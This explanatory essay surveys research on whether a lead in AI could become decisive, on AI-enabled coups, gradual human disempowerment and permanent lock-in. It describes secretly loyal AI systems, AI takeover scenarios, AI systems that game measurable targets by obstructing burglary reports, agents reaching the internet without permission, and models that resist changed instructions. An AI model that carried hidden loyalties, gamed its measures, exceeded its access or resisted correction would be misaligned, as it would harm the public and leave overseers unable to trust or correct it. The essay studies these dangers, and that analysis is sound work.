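Forethought's biggest doubt about whether a small lead would become decisive is that others could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar models much easier to build. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies might earn the most by, for example, having their AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. To keep the country's lead, the American government would have to ban trade that is profitable for its own companies.

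Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the scenario it considers most likely, a bloc of the United States and its allies extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Secrets might become easier to keep once AI does the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spies would have nobody to recruit if no human knew the important details, and that stopping AI systems from leaking would not be hard. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world, as long as others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. The claim about leaks is doubtful because OpenAI's own agents reached the internet without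 permission in July 2026. A thief who copied the model itself would also not need a human informant.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI, so the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It later added that monthly doubling looks more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first.

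*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND paper, uses thousands of simulations of a leading economy and a follower to test how much dominance depends on an intelligence explosion. In some simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. About 96% of these extreme cases included self-reinforcing AI progress. Most of the rest came from a slower loop, in which the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used more AI, learned from using it and earned more still. So a leader can become dominant without an intelligence explosion, though its lead rarely grew this large in the simulations.

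The 96% is not a forecast. Sytsma drew the strength of the AI feedback evenly from a mostly positive range, so more than 60% of all the simulations included self-reinforcing progress by assumption. The model also leaves out war, alliances and loss of control.

Sytsma tested what happened if the follower's side restricted the leader's computing power and hardware after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. When the leader pulled ahead more slowly, others had a better chance of stopping it from becoming dominant, even if they started late.

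### Seizing power with obedient AI

AI systems could seize power for themselves, or people could seize it with AI that obeys them. Better alignment makes the first less likely but could make the second easier, because an AI that does whatever its owner intends may also follow an order to stage a coup. A coup by people can also lead to an AI takeover. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, people who use AI to take power have to trust it and can't easily have other humans control it, which gives a misaligned system a chance to keep the power for itself.

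*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people might use AI to seize power. Davidson explained their reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

Today a coup needs the cooperation of many people, but AI could replace many of them. Military plotters do not need most of the army on their side at the start, but they have to convince soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new government, which is why they seize radio stations. Even after they win, they depend on the rest of society. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his own power, as happened in Venezuela, needs loyal judges, officials and legislators.

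The simplest route to decisive power is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to refuse illegal orders, so a president who wanted to overthrow the Constitution would get little help from them. Davidson warns that current law might allow military robots to be programmed to obey only the president. A leader would need only robots good enough to replace soldiers and control over their instructions, so this could happen without a fast takeoff or superintelligence. Building a robot army could take years, and a slow takeoff would allow that time. A fast takeoff could still add to the danger if governments bought the robots before legislators had decided whom the robots should obey.

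People inside an AI company could give its models secret loyalties, training them to serve those insiders while appearing to serve every customer. Davidson thinks 10% of military AI systems being secretly loyal might be enough to seize power, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This route depends on the loyal systems spreading undetected. A longer takeoff gives inspectors more time to find a hidden loyalty, but it also gives the systems more time to enter armies and ministries and to help train their successors.

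Takeoff speed matters most when a small group has exclusive access to the best AI. Such a group could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons while denying comparable systems to its opponents. Six months of exclusive access gives a much larger advantage when capability doubles every month than when it doubles every year. But a group could also gain exclusive access in a slow takeoff, for example if a head of state took control of all the leading developers.

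So two of these three routes work at any takeoff speed. A coup is still a danger in a slow takeoff where no developer is far ahead, because a loyal army is dangerous to its own country even if every other country has one just as good.

### The dangers of many winners

A slow takeoff might leave a dozen governments and companies with comparable AI. They could check one another, and people who disliked one system could switch to a different one. But there would also be more chances for someone to misuse AI, develop it carelessly or start a war.

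If twenty actors each have a 0.5% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is 63%. Suppose the alternative is a single winner with a 30% chance of becoming a permanent tyrant or losing control of its AI. The 63% is higher, but it includes disasters that people can recover from. The chance of a permanent disaster is only about 5% if one disaster in twenty is permanent, and 39% if half are. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often these disasters would be permanent and on whether a single winner's rule would last.

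Competition over AI could lead to war between rivals of similar strength. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count missiles and planes but cannot easily measure AI capability, so both sides might expect to win. Each might also automate more of its military to keep up, leaving people less time to make decisions in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating even nuclear launches. A slow takeoff would give governments more time to agree on limits, but it would also keep rivals of similar strength facing each other for longer.

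Competition can also lead careful developers to rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and everyone suffers if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose the first of two rivals to deploy AGI gains 100 if it is safe, the other gains nothing, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. A developer who deploys first loses 230 on average, compared with 300 for one who waits while the rival deploys. Both would do better if neither deployed, but if each expects the other to go ahead, each will hurry to deploy first.

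A worse catastrophe does not make waiting more attractive. If the catastrophe is a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 2,930 from deploying first and 3,000 from waiting. The difference is still 70 because the catastrophe adds the same expected loss to both options.

This cancellation requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys first. If a careful rival would deploy with only a 10% risk, a careless developer who lets it go first can expect to lose 100 instead of 230. A careless developer who accepts that its rival is safer should therefore wait, and a worse catastrophe would give it more reason to do so.

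Tan also predicts that warning shots will not deter such a race, because the prize remains. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that competition between companies is not yet that extreme, though neither company stopped. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains. In the example with equal risks, neither rival would gain anything by hurrying if they split the prize equally regardless of who deployed first.

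In this model, developers' behavior depends on how much they think they would lose by coming second. If they expect a fast takeoff to give the winner everything, they have a reason to cut corners now, even if takeoff later turns out to be slow enough for several of them to share the gains.

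## How control could be lost slowly

People could lose control even if no developer gained a decisive lead and nobody attempted a coup. The earlier example of a slow loss of influence assumed that people would keep handing decisions to AI systems and that the result would last. Several writers have tried to explain why both might happen.

### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano notes that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error, so it helps most with goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it may be much better at lowering reported crime than at preventing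 crime.

Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. Better policing could cut reports by at most 30%, but making burglaries hard to report could cut them by 80%. A police chief who tries a few policies a year might never think of obstructing reports, or might reject the idea as dishonest. A system that tests thousands of policies and keeps whatever lowers the number will probably find it.

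At first people would notice a flawed measure and choose a better one, such as a survey of households. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as AI systems run more of society, the fixes would become too complicated for people to design, so people would leave the design to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Companies would increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would grow richer on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money achieves. Eventually the systems' combined efforts would defeat any large attempt at reform.

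Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and corporate lobbyists already do similar things. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that such a half-controlled world could last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and undo the manipulation, but if people had already lost the power to do that, AI systems would soon control nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period might look brief to an onlooker, with a takeover by force following perhaps a year or so later. He had focused on it because it contains the last chances to prevent the disaster. In his account, people lose control slowly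 and can no longer regain it by the time AI systems suddenly take over.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of human influence that need not end in an attack. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another reason, which may matter more, is that these institutions could not function without people. The importance of that dependence is easy to miss because every known society has had it.

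In the economy, firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and that pay for labour has long been around 60% of output. If AI does the work, people lose most of that income. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to faster rivals. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so human ability declines before AI has caught up with it. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers who judged their prospects by their pay would feel secure until shortly before the collapse.

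Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could create ideas, spread them and respond to them without any human believers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

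Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies gave many rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. An automated state would depend on none of these people. The closest precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less answerable to its citizens.

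Rentier states are a mixed precedent. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a windfall. Oil states also still need workers. In 1978, striking oil workers stopped most of Iran's exports and helped to bring down the Shah. These states are some evidence of what happens when a government needs its people less, but no government has yet been able to do without them entirely.

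Normally a healthy institution can correct a failing one. A government can tax companies, and public opinion can restrain a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such corrections may only move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces the wages people lost to AI, but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the state later restricts voting, citizens have little to withhold in protest. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people likewise gains power over what they believe. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, and use the resulting laws to earn more.

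### How smaller shocks combine

That account doesn't require anything to break down, and the economy might even boom. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is about collapse instead. It calls a risk "decisive" if it comes from a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and "accumulative" if it comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until something it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

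Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts. Governments closely watch their citizens, who distrust them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail under the strain, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

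A simple model with invented numbers shows how the same attack could be survivable in one decade and ruinous in another, and why slower change helps on this route to catastrophe. Suppose a society can survive any shock of up to 100 points. Each year, disruptions caused by AI lower this limit by 12 points, and repairs raise it by 7. A cyberattack of 40 points is survivable at first, but after thirteen years the limit has fallen to 35 and the same attack would be fatal. If AI spread twice as fast and lowered the limit by 24 points a year, with repairs unchanged, the attack would become fatal after four years. If AI spread half as fast, repairs would keep up and the limit would never fall.

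Critics can object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world recovered from most of the disruption COVID-19 caused. Her case that a collapse would be permanent is therefore weaker than the case for permanence made by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe AI-run institutions that would still work and could keep people from regaining influence.

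### Competition without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how competition alone might exclude people. In his scenario, companies adopt AI software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they can make deals faster. Within a few years, they can mine, build and generate power without outside help.

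These companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies' production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of falling behind. He calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process because the result hardly depends on who takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if someone wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If he is right, shutting down one company's AI would achieve little because a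 competitor would take its place, while reducing the pressure to compete might achieve more.

The process does not depend on takeoff speed either. Critch also describes a fast version, in which automated organisations cover the Earth with factories little more than a year after their first release. The slower accounts may still be fairly quick. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He placed most of this risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths in the following decade. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

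### Does alignment have to fail?

Christiano's account describes what would happen if people failed to build AI that tries to do what they want. Critch thought that competition could cause a disaster even if AI systems were fairly well aligned, and Christiano disagreed. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain the danger to its board, and why a company whose AI served its shareholders would stop benefiting them.

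Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive would check its plans with the board regularly. These meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to consult it less, perhaps after the AI had warned of the consequences. Every board would wish that all the others would stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind. Small losses could add up. If nobody corrected the losses and each of 1,000 successive changes preserved 99.9% of what the owners wanted, only 37% would be left.

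A central example of misalignment, for Christiano, is an AI that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He also doubted that competition would put humane societies at much of a disadvantage. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its income, so that it can spend more on people, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that the group's share of the world economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, though simple compound growth gives a fall of only about a third. So the group could afford to care for people. Keeping people in control might reduce its share much more, because people would have to understand and approve decisions that rivals left to machines.

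Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends less on misaligned AI, because it also concerns whom the AI obeys. One author told a critic that companies, governments and other organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that their interests match the public's less well than people assume. An AI could faithfully serve a ministry that no longer needed citizens. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a "Phase 2" problem, which people face only after they have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse.

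*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so better decision-makers might give them more effective control over their circumstances. This is a good reply to anyone who counts every delegated decision as a loss. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still change doctors, but delegating decisions becomes dangerous when people can no longer take them back.

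### Would people turn back in time?

Shulman thought governments would stop Critch's disaster if they had honest AI advisers. A handful of countries have enough economic and military power to force a worldwide slowdown. Their leaders, told by these advisers that they themselves were going to die, would have the same kind of motive to cooperate as they have to avoid nuclear war. Critch was less confident and saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would each keep loosening their control until humanity died out.

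Shulman's argument works well against a story in which people run out of food and water, but less well against one in which they stay comfortable and lose influence. In the second case, an honest adviser would tell leaders that citizens will matter much less in twenty years, and the leaders might not mind. Ordinary citizens could ask their own AI systems for help, but a defender of the gradual account imagines the AI refusing. In this scenario, the AI tells the user that only massive reform of the government would restore people's influence. It declines to help destabilise the government because that would be illegal and because it is being monitored by other AI systems loyal to the government.

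Shareholders would have more leverage than workers, since they don't live on wages. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, however, so the example shows only that owners can lose influence.

Voters might resist more forcefully than Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it. In his view, people would form movements for and against AI, countries would take different paths, and some trends would reverse. Expectations alone could cause upheaval, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He uses "social singularity"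 to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it arrives.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline over decades is unlikely, but the criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise. Conflict would not necessarily help people keep control. Mass protests could lead a government to restrict AI, but they could also lead it to replace its police officers with machines that never refuse an order.

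### Measuring a loss of influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not respond to these problems as they emerge. People would first need to notice them, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the paper's argument needs more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

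METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic gives some idea of how much AI contributes to research, but not of who is in charge. A laboratory could leave nearly all its research to AI while its managers still decided what to study and when to stop.

It is harder to measure who makes the decisions. Suppose ministers reject 10% of their AI system's recommendations in 2030 and only 1% in 2035. The recommendations may have improved, or the ministers may have stopped reading them. A government could find out by occasionally inserting a deliberately bad recommendation and recording whether anyone objects. It could also switch the system off for a week each year to check whether the ministry can still function.

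### Permanent, or only bad?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live well, perhaps better than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that people rely on.

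People could probably still reverse the relative form in its early stages. They would still own property and hold legal authority, and some officials would still know how to run things without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become "effectively irreversible" because AI removes two weaknesses that ended many oppressive systems. Even totalitarian governments needed people to staff their security forces, and societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down, but a fully automated state would have neither problem.

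This is a good reason to expect such an order to last longer than earlier ones, but not proof that it would last forever. Automated states could fight one another, or their systems could fail. Shulman also imagines a world in which AI systems take over some countries while people keep control of others. In that world, much of humanity's potential might survive.

### What a slower takeoff changes

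The slow decline Christiano describes requires AI to spread widely through society, which becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. In a very fast takeoff, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside one laboratory. If control is lost, it is therefore more likely to be lost gradually when takeoff is slower. He still considers the problems worse when progress is fast.

Competitive pressure also increases when economies grow faster. Suppose keeping people in charge reduces a country's growth rate by a third. If the country grows by 2% a year and its rival by 3%, it takes 71 years to fall from equal size to half its rival's size. If the rates are 20% and 30%, it takes less than nine. A slower takeoff therefore gives a cautious country much longer to persuade others to adopt the same limits. More broadly, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*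 that human and institutional delays have given societies a margin for error, which AGI would remove by making everything happen faster.

People can become dependent on AI during a long takeoff. Suppose 6% of a country's experienced doctors, judges and engineers retire each year, and AI systems replace all the retirees. After an eight-month takeoff, 96% of the original professionals would still be working and could take over again in an emergency. After a fifteen-year takeoff, only about 40% would still be working. By then, companies would also have closed the offices and training schemes that would have produced their successors, and many voters would never have known life without these AI systems.

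How much a slower takeoff helps depends on what people do in its early years. They have the most bargaining power then, because employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers, but the harm is also hardest to see then, since wages may be rising. A law that gave citizens a lasting share of AI profits, or required human soldiers to approve the use of force at home, would be easier to win while a strike could still stop production.

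## What makes an outcome permanent

People who seize power often lose it. The Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh in April 1975 and set about remaking Cambodia, but the Vietnamese army drove them out of the city in January 1979. Lock-in means that some feature of the world becomes very likely to last for a very long time, and taking power does not guarantee that. Even if AI systems or their owners won power, suddenly or gradually, other people might still be able to undo the result.

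### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, who studies the long-term effects of AI, said in an interview that *What is lock-in* cites that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *What is lock-in* allows for small changes, so the Great Wall of China counts even though some of its bricks have moved. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a larger kind of lock-in in *Weak point in “most important century”*, where key facts about society, such as who holds power or which ideology dominates, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years.

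Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman used a different test in their 2022 report AGI and Lock-in. They define a feature as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply, even if the feature does not exist yet. For example, whether the United States or China dominates the world after AGI might determine what kinds of government are possible a thousand years later, even if the government changed many times in between.

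In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the definition based on uncertainty the best available. He worries more about rulers who could change society but never want to than about a state that nobody can leave, which is what the word "lock-in" suggests. His preferred definition makes lock-in a matter of degree, because nobody can say exactly how far uncertainty must fall.

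None of these definitions requires a takeover, or even a bad result. Karnofsky finds lock-in scary by default but allows that locking in human rights protections could be good. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides the permanent dystopias he fears into three kinds. In the first, a small group forces a dystopia on everyone else. The other two could happen without a ruler, if people all dislike their society but can't coordinate to change it, or if they want a society that falls far short of what they could have had.

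### The arithmetic of persistence

If an order has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t. At 1% a year, it has an even chance of ending within about 69 years, which is its half-life. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 7 in 10 million.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
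|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 7 in 10 million | About a million years | 99.9% | 50% |

No track record could show that a regime had reached the bottom row. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of reversal was that low, an observer would need to watch the regime for more than four million years and see none. Anyone who claims that a regime would last that long has to base the claim on how the regime works.

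Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of ending makes very long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. If a regime has a 90% chance of facing a 1% yearly risk and a 10% chance of facing a yearly risk of only 1 in 10 million, its average risk is about 0.9%. A regime known to face a 0.9% risk every year would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. This regime has about a 9% chance, nearly all of it from the possibility that its rulers have found a way to make it stable. So even someone who thinks stable regimes are probably impossible has some reason to worry about them.

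Human extinction comes closest to having no yearly chance of reversal, since nobody would be left to reverse it, but it might not end civilisation permanently. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth eventually. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%.

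### How AGI could remove the causes of change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without error, pursue them competently, and prevent anything from disrupting that pursuit. Institutions built this way could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

In MacAskill's version of the argument, a dominant country, alliance or world government trains an AGI to understand its constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. The government then gives this AGI command of the police and the army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that their goals still match.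 MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court interprets the American constitution.

If an AGI preserves a ruler's goals, death no longer brings change. Rulers have always been succeeded by heirs or allies with slightly different goals, and each generation has replaced the one before. An AGI doesn't age, and a stored copy still has the same goals after a thousand years. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

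If AI systems competently pursued the rulers' goals, the rulers would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might disobey, as in the fully automated state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The rulers would also make fewer mistakes, because they would have better forecasts of droughts, epidemics and discontent.

Outsiders are harder for a regime to deal with. It would be safe from them if it ruled the whole world, if AGI systems enforced a treaty with its rivals, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. New inventions could still make it vulnerable, but MacAskill expects them to become rarer as society approaches "technological maturity", the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it ever will.

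The table uses invented figures to illustrate why a regime needs all these protections together. It starts with a 1% yearly risk from four causes, which AGI removes one at a time.

| Cause of change | Yearly risk | How AGI might remove it | Half-life once this and the causes above are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | 0.4% | Stored copies keep the founders' goals | 115 years |
| Revolt and disloyalty | 0.3% | Automated soldiers and officials obey | 231 years |
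| Disasters and mistakes | 0.1% | Better forecasts, with backups far apart | 346 years |
| Foreign attack | 0.2% | World rule, enforced treaties or strong defences | No limit |

A regime with complete control at home but a 0.2% yearly chance of being conquered would probably fall within four centuries. The largest remaining risk limits how long a regime can last, so removing most causes of change is not nearly enough to make one last a million years.

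AGI and Lock-in is about what would be feasible. Its central claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that this will happen or that it would be good. The scheme also requires aligning an AGI with a complicated constitution, which nobody yet knows how to do. A misaligned AGI that had taken over would have a similar problem, because it would have to align its own successors.

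### Would the goals stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it constantly changes and decays.

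People who think lock-in is possible can reply that these examples lack what the constitutional scheme provides. A city changes because new people move in and old residents die, and its residents have no perfect copy of the founders to consult. Programmers change software because they want it to do something new. Riedel argued in informal notes, which Karnofsky cites, that digital error correction could make a society extremely stable.

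Suppose a regime keeps five copies of its original AGI, each with a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupted. Every year it compares them and replaces any that differ from the majority. The corruption survives only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. With fifteen copies, the probability is less than one in a trillion.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they all share a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of corrupting every copy at once, the half-life is about 6,900 years however many copies there are. Such a flaw might be in the design of the chips or in the program that compares the copies.

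Error correction also preserves only the AGI, and the world it governs will change. A constitution written in 2040 might protect every "person" but leave unclear whether that includes a digital copy of someone's mind. The original AGI would have to decide, and its answer could depend on who explained the question. The AGI's goals may drift if the regime lets it learn, but if the regime freezes it, newer systems may become too complex for it to check. A regime could avoid the second problem by no longer developing better AI, but only if it had no rivals.

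Experiments on today's AI agents give a little evidence about goal drift. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their assigned goals when the task was long and other people or information pushed them towards a different goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed it to prioritise emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly over 30 rounds.

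Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the experiments. In a regime whose AI systems inherit work from their predecessors, a small error could therefore pass from one system to the next.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed a model's instructions halfway through, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. In a locked-in regime, such agents would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their goals.

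All of these tests lasted a few dozen rounds and concerned goals written in a prompt, so they provide little evidence about goals that training has built into a model. Studies of agents that update themselves are more relevant. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses "intent drift" for successive updates that move an agent's priorities away from its intended goals, and "evaluator drift" for changes in the standards that decide which updates to keep. Evaluator drift is the greater threat to a regime that relies on checking, because the agent would keep passing the checks. According to *SEABench* (2026), earlier work had shown that agents became less safe overall after changing themselves, but could not prove that the changes were the cause. Its benchmark is designed to trace individual failures to particular changes.

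AI systems currently do not keep their goals reliably enough for the scheme to work. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 suggests this could change, and a superintelligence might solve the problem for its owners or for itself. But stability for a few dozen rounds falls far short of a failure rate of 7 in 10 million a year.

### Rivals and surprises

To be permanent, a regime needs to be safe from other powers as well as have stable goals. Hanson thinks a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. He argues that, of the scenarios MacAskill offers, only a very fast takeoff with a single winner could produce one ruler with permanent values, and he considers that unlikely. He adds that a power that ruled Earth would probably meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but people would still have to live under the regime until then.

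Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He expects technology to reduce most sources of change, such as death, natural disasters and the limits of government control, but thinks competition between societies might continue. That competition could also end if one power won, the great powers divided the galaxy between them, or settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack.

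Competition might not prevent lock-in either. Hanson notes that it could eventually select the "fittest" values and make them common everywhere. Karnofsky describes a galaxy full of digital beings who do little except work and gather resources, because any society that relaxed would lose to one that didn't. This outcome could be as hard to escape as a dictatorship, even though no one would have chosen it. Karnofsky contrasts it with true dynamism, in which important events remain unpredictable, and suggests that people might need to protect dynamism deliberately.

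Nobody can list all the events that might disrupt a regime over a million years, which is a strong reason to doubt any precise figure. Past rulers failed to foresee printing, gunpowder and new religions. Surprises would be limited if there are only so many things to invent, but scientists do not know how close a superintelligence would get to that limit.

The claim that societies become less flexible over time is also disputed. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) considers three of his claims contentious: that society is relatively malleable today, that people can shape future values, and that history shows a pattern of early flexibility followed by rigidity.

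### Persistence without a perfect lock

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that an event can shape the distant future without fixing anything completely. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. He would count the effects of a world dictatorship even though the dictator might later give up power or reconsider their values, because dictators usually want to keep their power and seldom have to answer people who disagree with them.

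Some of his examples involve no force. Parents or governments might be able to choose the values of the next generation, whether human or artificial. Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, people who design their successors to agree with them could end it, even if they meant well. A believer might also alter their own brain so that no evidence could change their mind.

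Temporary power can also become permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their rule for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether leaders can hold power permanently depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 90% chance of surviving the first decade and the same chance of surviving each later period, with each period twice as long as the last. They then have about a 17% chance of surviving seventeen periods, which total more than a million years. If their risk of failure also halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. With a constant 10% risk every decade, they would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. The first few decades matter most, because the leaders are weakest then.

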